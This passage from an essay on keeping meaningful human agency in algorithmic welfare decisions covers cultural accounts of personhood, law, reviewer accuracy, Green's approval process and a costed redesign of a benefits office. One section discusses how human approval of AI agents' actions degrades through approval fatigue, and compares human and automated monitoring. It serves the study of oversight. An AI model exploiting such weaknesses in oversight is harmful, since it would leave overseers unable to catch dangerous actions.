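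American law has also changed since Jones wrote, with new rules on human reviewers in California and Colorado. If culture explains the American position in 2017, it probably left legislators a great deal of choice. A change in the culture within a decade is less likely, because the federal government moved toward deregulation during part of the same period.

### Confucian and African accounts of the person

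Surveys can show only what people prefer. Some philosophers go further and claim that people are relational by nature, so any account of agency that starts from a separate individual is wrong in every culture.

The philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont find such a view in Confucian texts and call it role ethics. In their reading, a person consists of the roles they live in with particular other people, such as daughter, teacher or official, and there is no individual who exists before those roles. We would then start by asking whether the benefits officer acted well as an official towards this claimant, rather than whether they decided "for themselves". An officer who had four minutes and never found out why the wages arrived together probably didn't act well in that role.

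In the Confucian *Classic of Filial Piety*, obeying a father's every order does not make someone a good son, and a minister should protest when a ruler is about to do wrong. Likewise, an officer who lives by a role and notices a faulty flag would have a duty to object to it rather than simply obey the people above them. On this view, a manager who forbids overrides takes away the officer's freedom and also makes it impossible to do the job properly. Other scholars think Ames and Rosemont go too far and that Confucian texts allow for a self that can reflect on its roles and criticise them.

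*Ubuntu* is a southern African word for humanity, which people often explain with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In a 1984 essay on African thought more broadly, the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that people acquire personhood over time by taking on obligations in a community, and that they can fail to acquire it. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye replied that this gives the community too large a role. He accepted that people are social by nature, but argued that they can also reason, choose, and reject what their community expects.

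Their disagreement affects who has standing to object to an algorithmic decision. If a community grants personhood, a claimant whom it regards as a cheat may have little standing to object to being flagged for fraud. On Gyekye's view, the claimant has that standing from the beginning. Designing a procedure around "the African view" of the person would therefore be a mistake, since African philosophers disagree about personhood as much as European philosophers disagree about individualism.

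Relational accounts suggest some changes that individual rights leave out. A stopped benefit affects a whole household, so the office could let relatives take part in the appeal. A neighbour who works for the same employer may know that everyone's wages were late. The officer could discuss doubtful flags with colleagues before deciding, as long as they don't just defer to whoever is most senior.

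These accounts also tend to support more contact between official and claimant than Article 22 requires. They add a premise that the argument from dignity lacked, which is that respect exists only in a relationship between people. If so, a program can't provide it, however accurate the program is. But Huq's difficulty remains, because hurried officials often fail to provide respect too.

### One concept or several

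Philosophers describe disagreements like this one by separating a concept from particular conceptions of it, as John Rawls did for justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People who disagree about what justice requires can still share the concept if they agree, for example, that just institutions don't make arbitrary distinctions between people. Their rival accounts of which distinctions are arbitrary are conceptions of justice.

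Meaningful human agency could work in the same way. The concept would be that a person can shape a decision for reasons that bear on the case. In an independent conception, the reviewer does this by forming a judgement and standing by it when the machine disagrees, and in a relational one, by fulfilling a duty to the claimant, perhaps together with colleagues. Under either conception, an officer who confirms every flag without reading it fails to exercise meaningful agency.

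Showing that all cultures share a concept of agency proves nothing if the concept is vague enough to fit any practice, so it has to exclude some practices. Suppose an officer reads each file but always does what a senior colleague suggests, and the colleague never looks at the evidence. People may admire the officer's loyalty, but nothing in the file would have changed the outcome, so nobody exercised agency over the claim in the sense that matters to the claimant. If the colleague did look at the evidence and would have responded to it, the two of them together could have exercised agency in this sense, even though the officer deferred.

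If people somewhere insisted that the first arrangement was a fully human decision, they might have a different concept of agency, or they might share the concept and care more about loyalty. The surveys can't settle which, because none of them covered such a case. They show that people differ in how much weight they give to control and in what they fear, as one would expect if people share a concept of agency but differ in their conceptions of it and their priorities.

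International agreements give some support to the idea that cultures share a concept of agency. According to *From digital rights to international human rights*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, states inside and outside Europe have ratified the Council of Europe's Convention 108+ on data protection. It gives each person a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them "without having his or her views taken into consideration". An African Union convention that entered into force in June 2023 also provides for a right to a human decision.

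Texts specifically about AI use similar language. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its parties to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, call for human agency and oversight. Under UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, states should always be able to attribute responsibility for AI systems to people or legal entities, and human oversight includes oversight by the public as well as by individuals. The recommendation also describes people as interconnected parts of a greater whole, so UNESCO's members evidently didn't think that a relational view of the person ruled out human oversight.

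However, people can use the same word and mean different things by it. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* notes that the EU's AI Act uses the word "dignity" six times without explicitly defining it, and that philosophers interpret the word in several ways. Negotiators may agree on such a word because each government can read its own view into it. For example, a government that thinks dignity requires a human decision could sign the same sentence as one that thinks it requires an accurate decision.

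Agreement about what *breaks* a rule is therefore better evidence. The European and South Korean tests both exclude a merely formal human role, so an office whose clerk signed every refusal without opening the file would struggle to meet either. Imitation may explain part of this agreement, since European data protection law has influenced many countries. But local lawyers would probably find an imported rule harder to apply to new cases if it made no sense to them.

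Governments and companies can use culture as an excuse. A ministry could cite Ge and colleagues to argue that Chinese claimants care less about control and don't need a reviewer. That conclusion doesn't follow from an average rating of 3.72 out of 5, and no average could justify denying protection to a claimant who does care. The people who claim to speak for a culture in such arguments are often those a reviewer or an appeal would inconvenience. Confucian and African accounts of the person don't support their case either, because both can justify stronger duties towards a claimant.

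The opposite mistake is to apply one country's procedure elsewhere and treat every departure from it as a failure. If claimants don't use individual complaint forms but would complain through a village association or a union, a regulator who counts forms will wrongly conclude that they are satisfied. An office that lets officers discuss flags in pairs may look less rigorous than one where each officer decides alone, yet catch more errors.

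Researchers could test that by giving officers in two countries the same files, time and rules about overrides, then randomly assigning half of each group to decide alone and half to decide in pairs. If pairs caught more wrong flags in one country and single officers caught more in the other, culture would have changed how to secure agency. To find out whether culture changes the concept of agency, the researchers would also have to describe the loyal officer and the senior colleague who never looks at the evidence to people in both countries, and ask whether anyone had really decided the claim.

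## Whether agency can survive better and faster systems

Officers can disagree with a model, alone or in pairs, only while their office pays them to read the files. As models get faster and more accurate, the office has less reason to pay, and the officers may have less to add. The strongest argument that reviewers can't keep their agency under these conditions has four premises and a conclusion:

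1. Organisations adopt algorithms because they are faster, cheaper or more accurate than staff.
2. A reviewer has agency only if they can depart from the output for reasons of their own.
3. A reviewer who can't tell which outputs are wrong adds errors by departing from them.
4. Organisations that measure errors and costs will discourage departures.
5. So reviewers either lose their agency or keep it at the price of accuracy.

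Even a manager who cared only about claimants would want fewer overrides if most of them were mistakes, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone being lazy or callous. It gets stronger as the model improves. If one flag in 100 is wrong, an officer reduces the number of errors only if the share of wrong flags they reverse is more than 99 times the share of correct flags they reverse.

Green similarly quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that overseeing an automated system can be "an impossible task". An organisation adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

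The conclusion doesn't follow directly, because agency requires that a reviewer *can* depart from the output, and an expert who reads every file and almost always agrees still can. An organisation could discourage reviewers from departing from it without taking away their ability to do so, but in practice organisations often take that ability away by cutting the time per file or, as in Poland's employment offices, by making staff afraid to disagree.

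### Accuracy and cost

Whether officials should override an algorithm depends partly on why their organisation adopted it. If the benefits office bought its model because it was more accurate than the officers, the officers' overrides will probably make the results worse. If the office bought it because it was cheap, the officers may be the better judges, and a manager who measures errors should encourage them to disagree with the model.

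Organisations do adopt inaccurate systems. Green reports that Detroit's police chief admitted his department's facial recognition system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. An investigator who rejected every match from such a system would rarely be wrong.

This reply works less well as models improve. Vaccaro and colleagues' results compare each combination with the better of the human or the model alone, so they do not justify Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to worse outcomes. If a model's accuracy rose from 80 to 95 per cent, and the accuracy of officers using it rose from 78 to 88 per cent, the gap would grow from two points to seven, but claimants would face fewer errors. A manager who noticed the seven-point gap might still tell the officers to stop intervening.

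### Whether reviewers can spot wrong outputs

Research from 2026 gives mixed support to the premise about reviewers' errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, people answered questions in teams with AI systems. People alone got just over a third right, while the teams got 81.7 per cent right. Only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from both AI responses.

Someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers would have got about three quarters of the questions right. The teams did better than that, so people seem to have found some correct answers that neither system offered. They improved the result even though they were much worse than the AI at the task and rarely departed from its answers. But when the two answers conflicted, people could tell that at least one was wrong, whereas the benefits officer sees a single flag and has no such warning.

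In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 80 participants saw an AI system's predictions without any explanation, and 24 of them made more accurate decisions than the system. Some of the 24 may just have been lucky. Explanations designed to persuade didn't help.

The result also depends on the task. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) cites research in which dermatologists and a neural network together classified images of suspected skin cancer more accurately than either did alone. It also cites a study of a program that detects deceptive statements, in which accuracy fell when people could overrule the program. A fraud check is more like detecting lies than diagnosing skin cancer, so an officer with four minutes may make the result less accurate by overruling the system.

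Reviewers should do better when they know something the system doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains why with a mathematical model in which people treat AI advice as separate evidence even when it comes from facts they have already considered. For example, an officer might become suspicious because a claimant's income doubled, then count that fact twice by growing more suspicious when the system flags the claimant because of the same increase.

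In this model, when the person and the system have largely the same information, it is better to let one of them decide alone than to have the system advise the person. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how people behave, but it is a reason for the office to change what officers know as well as how much time they have. An officer gains little from spending ten more minutes rereading the same form, but could use that time to call the employer and learn why the wages arrived together.

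Green mentions a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child protection staff were able to override many of the errors made by a tool that scored reports of neglect and abuse. So the premise isn't true of all reviewers, though it may well be true of most who have only the information the system has.

### Disagreements about values

Some departures from a model's recommendation can't add errors because they aren't about accuracy. A model may correctly predict that a claimant will struggle to repay a debt, but an officer must still decide whether the hardship is bad enough to waive the debt, and no later fact will show that the officer was wrong. The office could discourage waivers to save money, but it couldn't claim that this improved accuracy.

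An algorithm can still influence such decisions without the officer noticing. Green cites experiments in which risk assessments led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations in simulated bail and sentencing decisions. An officer who sees a repayment score may similarly give less thought to hardship. The office could reduce this danger by hiding the score until the officer has considered hardship.

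### Choosing the rule instead of the case

People might also keep their agency by choosing how a system decides. Dowding and Taylor describe this as adopting a disposition to choose instead of making the final choice. For example, someone who wants to watch more classic films could adjust a streaming service's algorithm to favour them. The algorithm would still pick each film, but its picks would reflect the viewer's reason for adjusting it.

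A manager who decides how strong the evidence must be to stop a claim has agency of this kind over thousands of claims. The manager needs to know what the rule does in practice, but can't check every claim. As Dowding and Taylor point out, someone who monitored every decision perfectly might as well make them all. The manager therefore has to rely on samples, tests and outside auditors.

This answers the argument only for the people who set the rule. When discretion moves from officers to designers, the officers lose it unless they help choose the threshold. Dowding and Taylor also limit their analysis to people who have some say in whether or how to use an algorithm. A claimant can't switch benefits offices the way a viewer can switch streaming services.

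### Agents that take many steps

Choosing the rule matters more when nobody can check every step. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and email. In a benefits office, an agent could fetch bank records, write to an employer, compare dates and draft a decision. If each claim took 200 steps and an officer spent 15 seconds approving each step, the officer would spend 50 minutes per claim on approvals.

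Programmers already work with such agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its products, found some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of agents' actions on very simple tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

The study also examined Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let it act without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical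 context or a correction, so they often knew something the agent didn't.

These users differ from a benefits officer because they chose the task and can often run the program to see whether it works. An officer may never find out that a stopped claim was honest. The study also covers only one company's customers, and Anthropic's own model classified their behaviour.

Requiring people to approve every step can fail even when they have time to do it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the company also says that automated review matched or outperformed manual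 review on every measure it tested.

In that comparison, according to the technology blog Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated classifier caught 937 (89 per cent). People blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a high catch rate is less impressive if the classifier also blocks many harmless commands. Still, the decline within a session is consistent with approval fatigue, and it supports the claim that reviewers of fast systems miss most errors.

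The same users rejected 39 per cent of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. Another explanation is that plans involve choices people care about, while most commands are routine. Either way, an officer who reviews a plan has a better chance to shape the work than one who approves 200 steps.

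The benefits office could therefore ask officers to approve the agent's plan and any action that is hard to undo, such as stopping a payment or telling an employer about suspected fraud. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, 200 steps would include one or two such actions, although a benefits agent might take more.

Agents can also stop and ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Asking makes it easier to supervise, but an agent that mistakes late wages for fraud may not be uncertain, and so may never ask.

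### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green accepts much of the argument about reviewers and concludes that governments should regulate the decision to adopt an algorithm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion and seven required meaningful human input.

He finds two flaws in these policies. People can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require, and the promise of oversight makes flawed algorithms look safe. An agency can praise an algorithm for being better than its staff, and when critics find errors, reply that the staff will correct the errors.

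In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, if they also used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and that if scores do change sentences, the court should have examined more closely their quality and whether they belong in sentencing.

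Oversight policies can also protect the people who chose the system from blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The investigators could have done better, but they hadn't chosen a system that was nearly always wrong.

Green proposes a two-stage process. In the first stage, the government agency writes a report that justifies using an algorithm at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be off limits however accurate the system was. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness requires transparency and rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, with a higher standard when mistakes do more harm.

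| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, with little or no human involvement | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

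If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the staff who would use the system. The agency also needs a plan to monitor what staff do after launch. None of the policies Green surveyed required a test of the combination before deployment.

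In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body approves or rejects the plan. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before city departments there can use a surveillance technology, they must report on its uses and effects, and the city council must approve it after a public meeting.

Under this process, the benefits office could probably automate much of its check for shared bank accounts. But before relying on officers to catch wrong income flags, it would have to show that they can. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system, which also knows the most about it.

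### Protecting the claimant as well as the public

Green's process gives the public more agency, but it doesn't give an individual claimant more. A council could approve a model that it knows will wrongly stop 20 claims in every 1,000, because the savings seem worth it. Each of those 20 claimants still needs somebody to look at their payslip, even if they voted for the council. Most voters will never claim the benefit, and some may resent people who do.

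Banning certain uses protects minorities from the worst systems, but it doesn't correct individual mistakes by a system that the council was right to approve. Green objects that rights to human intervention depend on people requesting a review, but without those rights a claimant has no way to challenge an approved system's mistake.

The legal scholar Johann Laux supports Green's demand for evidence and adds protections against the overseers themselves. He calls the approach "institutionalised distrust", an idea he takes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. Democracies earn trust partly by assuming that officials may be incompetent or self-interested, which is why they have elections and independent courts. Laux applies the same assumption to people who oversee AI, in six principles:

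- **Justification:** overseers must show that they are competent, preferably through tests.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they don't come to depend on the companies they audit.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide, which makes it harder for one person's bad motives or errors to settle the result.
- **Limited powers:** no single oversight body controls everything, and others can check its work.
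- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can appeal or go to court when oversight fails.
- **Transparency:** the public can learn who oversees a system, how they do it and how well it works.

The right to appeal is the most direct answer to the objection to Green, because it lets a claimant challenge both the flag and the officer's review of it. Rotating auditors and publishing test results can also protect claimants who never complain.

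The principles can conflict. For example, rotating auditors every two years may remove them just after they have learned how the model works. Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling judgements, so a rule like the AI Act's two-person check would need a third person if its purpose were to improve accuracy. He also warns that evidence about oversight can seem more certain than it is, because people agree more easily on what counts as an injury than on what counts as fair.

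### Remedies for the reviewer's job

Institutions can require better oversight, but the office still has to change what its reviewers do. The premise that reviewers can't tell which outputs are wrong may not hold if each reviewer gets fewer files and uses the extra time to find new information. The employer has to pay for the smaller caseloads, since a vendor doesn't control how many files a reviewer gets.

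Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the output challenges the same premise. Green lists this among the measures that can improve how people use algorithms. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a stricter version, in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently and a second person decides only if the first two disagree.

Suppose officers are right 70 per cent of the time and the model 80 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. The first officer and the model are both right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of cases. They disagree in 38 per cent, and a second officer decides those cases and gets 70 per cent of them right, which adds 26.6 percentage points. The total is 82.6 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the model alone.

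If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, the same procedure would reach only 86.8 per cent, so the officers would make the results worse. The break-even point is a model accuracy of about 84.5 per cent. If better information raised the officers' accuracy to 80 per cent, they would improve on any model less than about 94 per cent accurate. In practice, officers and models often make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of review. Reviewers can still be useful when the model is better, but they have to meet a higher standard.

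Organisations will not necessarily discourage officers from departing from a system's recommendations. If an office seeds test files with errors, a manager can see which officers catch them and has a reason to protect those officers' freedom to disagree with the system. The office can also find out when attention fades. If officers caught far fewer seeded errors after their fiftieth file, it could change their tasks before then. The tests include only errors that somebody thought to insert, so they may not show whether officers would catch new kinds.

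Human agency may not reduce accuracy if people decide only selected cases. Officers would decide cases where they can get information the model lacks or where values are at stake, and the model would decide the rest. But if the office refers only cases where the model's confidence is low, nobody will see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The office should therefore also refer a random sample.

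### The benefits office, redesigned

The benefits office could combine these remedies. Suppose 80 of its 120 daily flags concern shared bank accounts and 40 concern irregular income. Officers take two minutes to check each shared account and note the reason.

For the income files, an officer first reads the claim without seeing the flag or score and records whether the income seems to have an honest explanation. The pile also contains ten ordinary claims and five test files. If the officer thinks a flagged claim is honest, a colleague reads it independently, and the claim goes through if both agree. Otherwise an officer phones the claimant, explains the flag and asks about the income before deciding. The office also fully investigates two randomly chosen closed files a day.

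All the figures here are hypothetical:

| Task | Files per day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check shared bank accounts | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| Judge income files without the score | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Judge ordinary claims mixed in with them | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Judge test files | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Give a second opinion | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| Phone claimants before deciding | 30 | 15 | 450 |
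| Investigate closed files | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| **Total** | | | **1,080** |

This takes 18 hours of staff time a day rather than eight, so the office needs two and a quarter officers instead of one. At 30 euros an hour and 220 working days a year, the extra ten hours a day cost 66,000 euros a year. Phone calls take the most time. If the office messaged the 30 claimants first and half replied with a payslip that an officer could check in five minutes, this work would take 300 minutes instead of 450.

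Officers will still expect most files in the income pile to be suspicious, because 40 of the 55 carry real flags. Adding more ordinary claims would reduce this weakness in the design but take more time.

The argument's conclusion leaves out the option of using more staff time to preserve agency. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes the extra time prevents. If eight of the 40 income flags are wrong, and officers catch six of them instead of two, the extra ten hours save four people a day from wrongly losing their benefit. That takes two and a half hours of staff time per person, which costs 75 euros, provided officers don't also let more fraud through.

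If the model improved until only one income flag in 100 was wrong, the same catch rates would save one person every five days. Saving each person would then take 50 hours of staff time, which would cost 1,500 euros. An office might still pay this to protect someone's only income. Or it might phone fewer claimants, check a random sample, and spend the money on clearer notices and faster appeals. Claimants and the public would keep much of their agency under that arrangement, but officers would lose most of theirs over individual claims.
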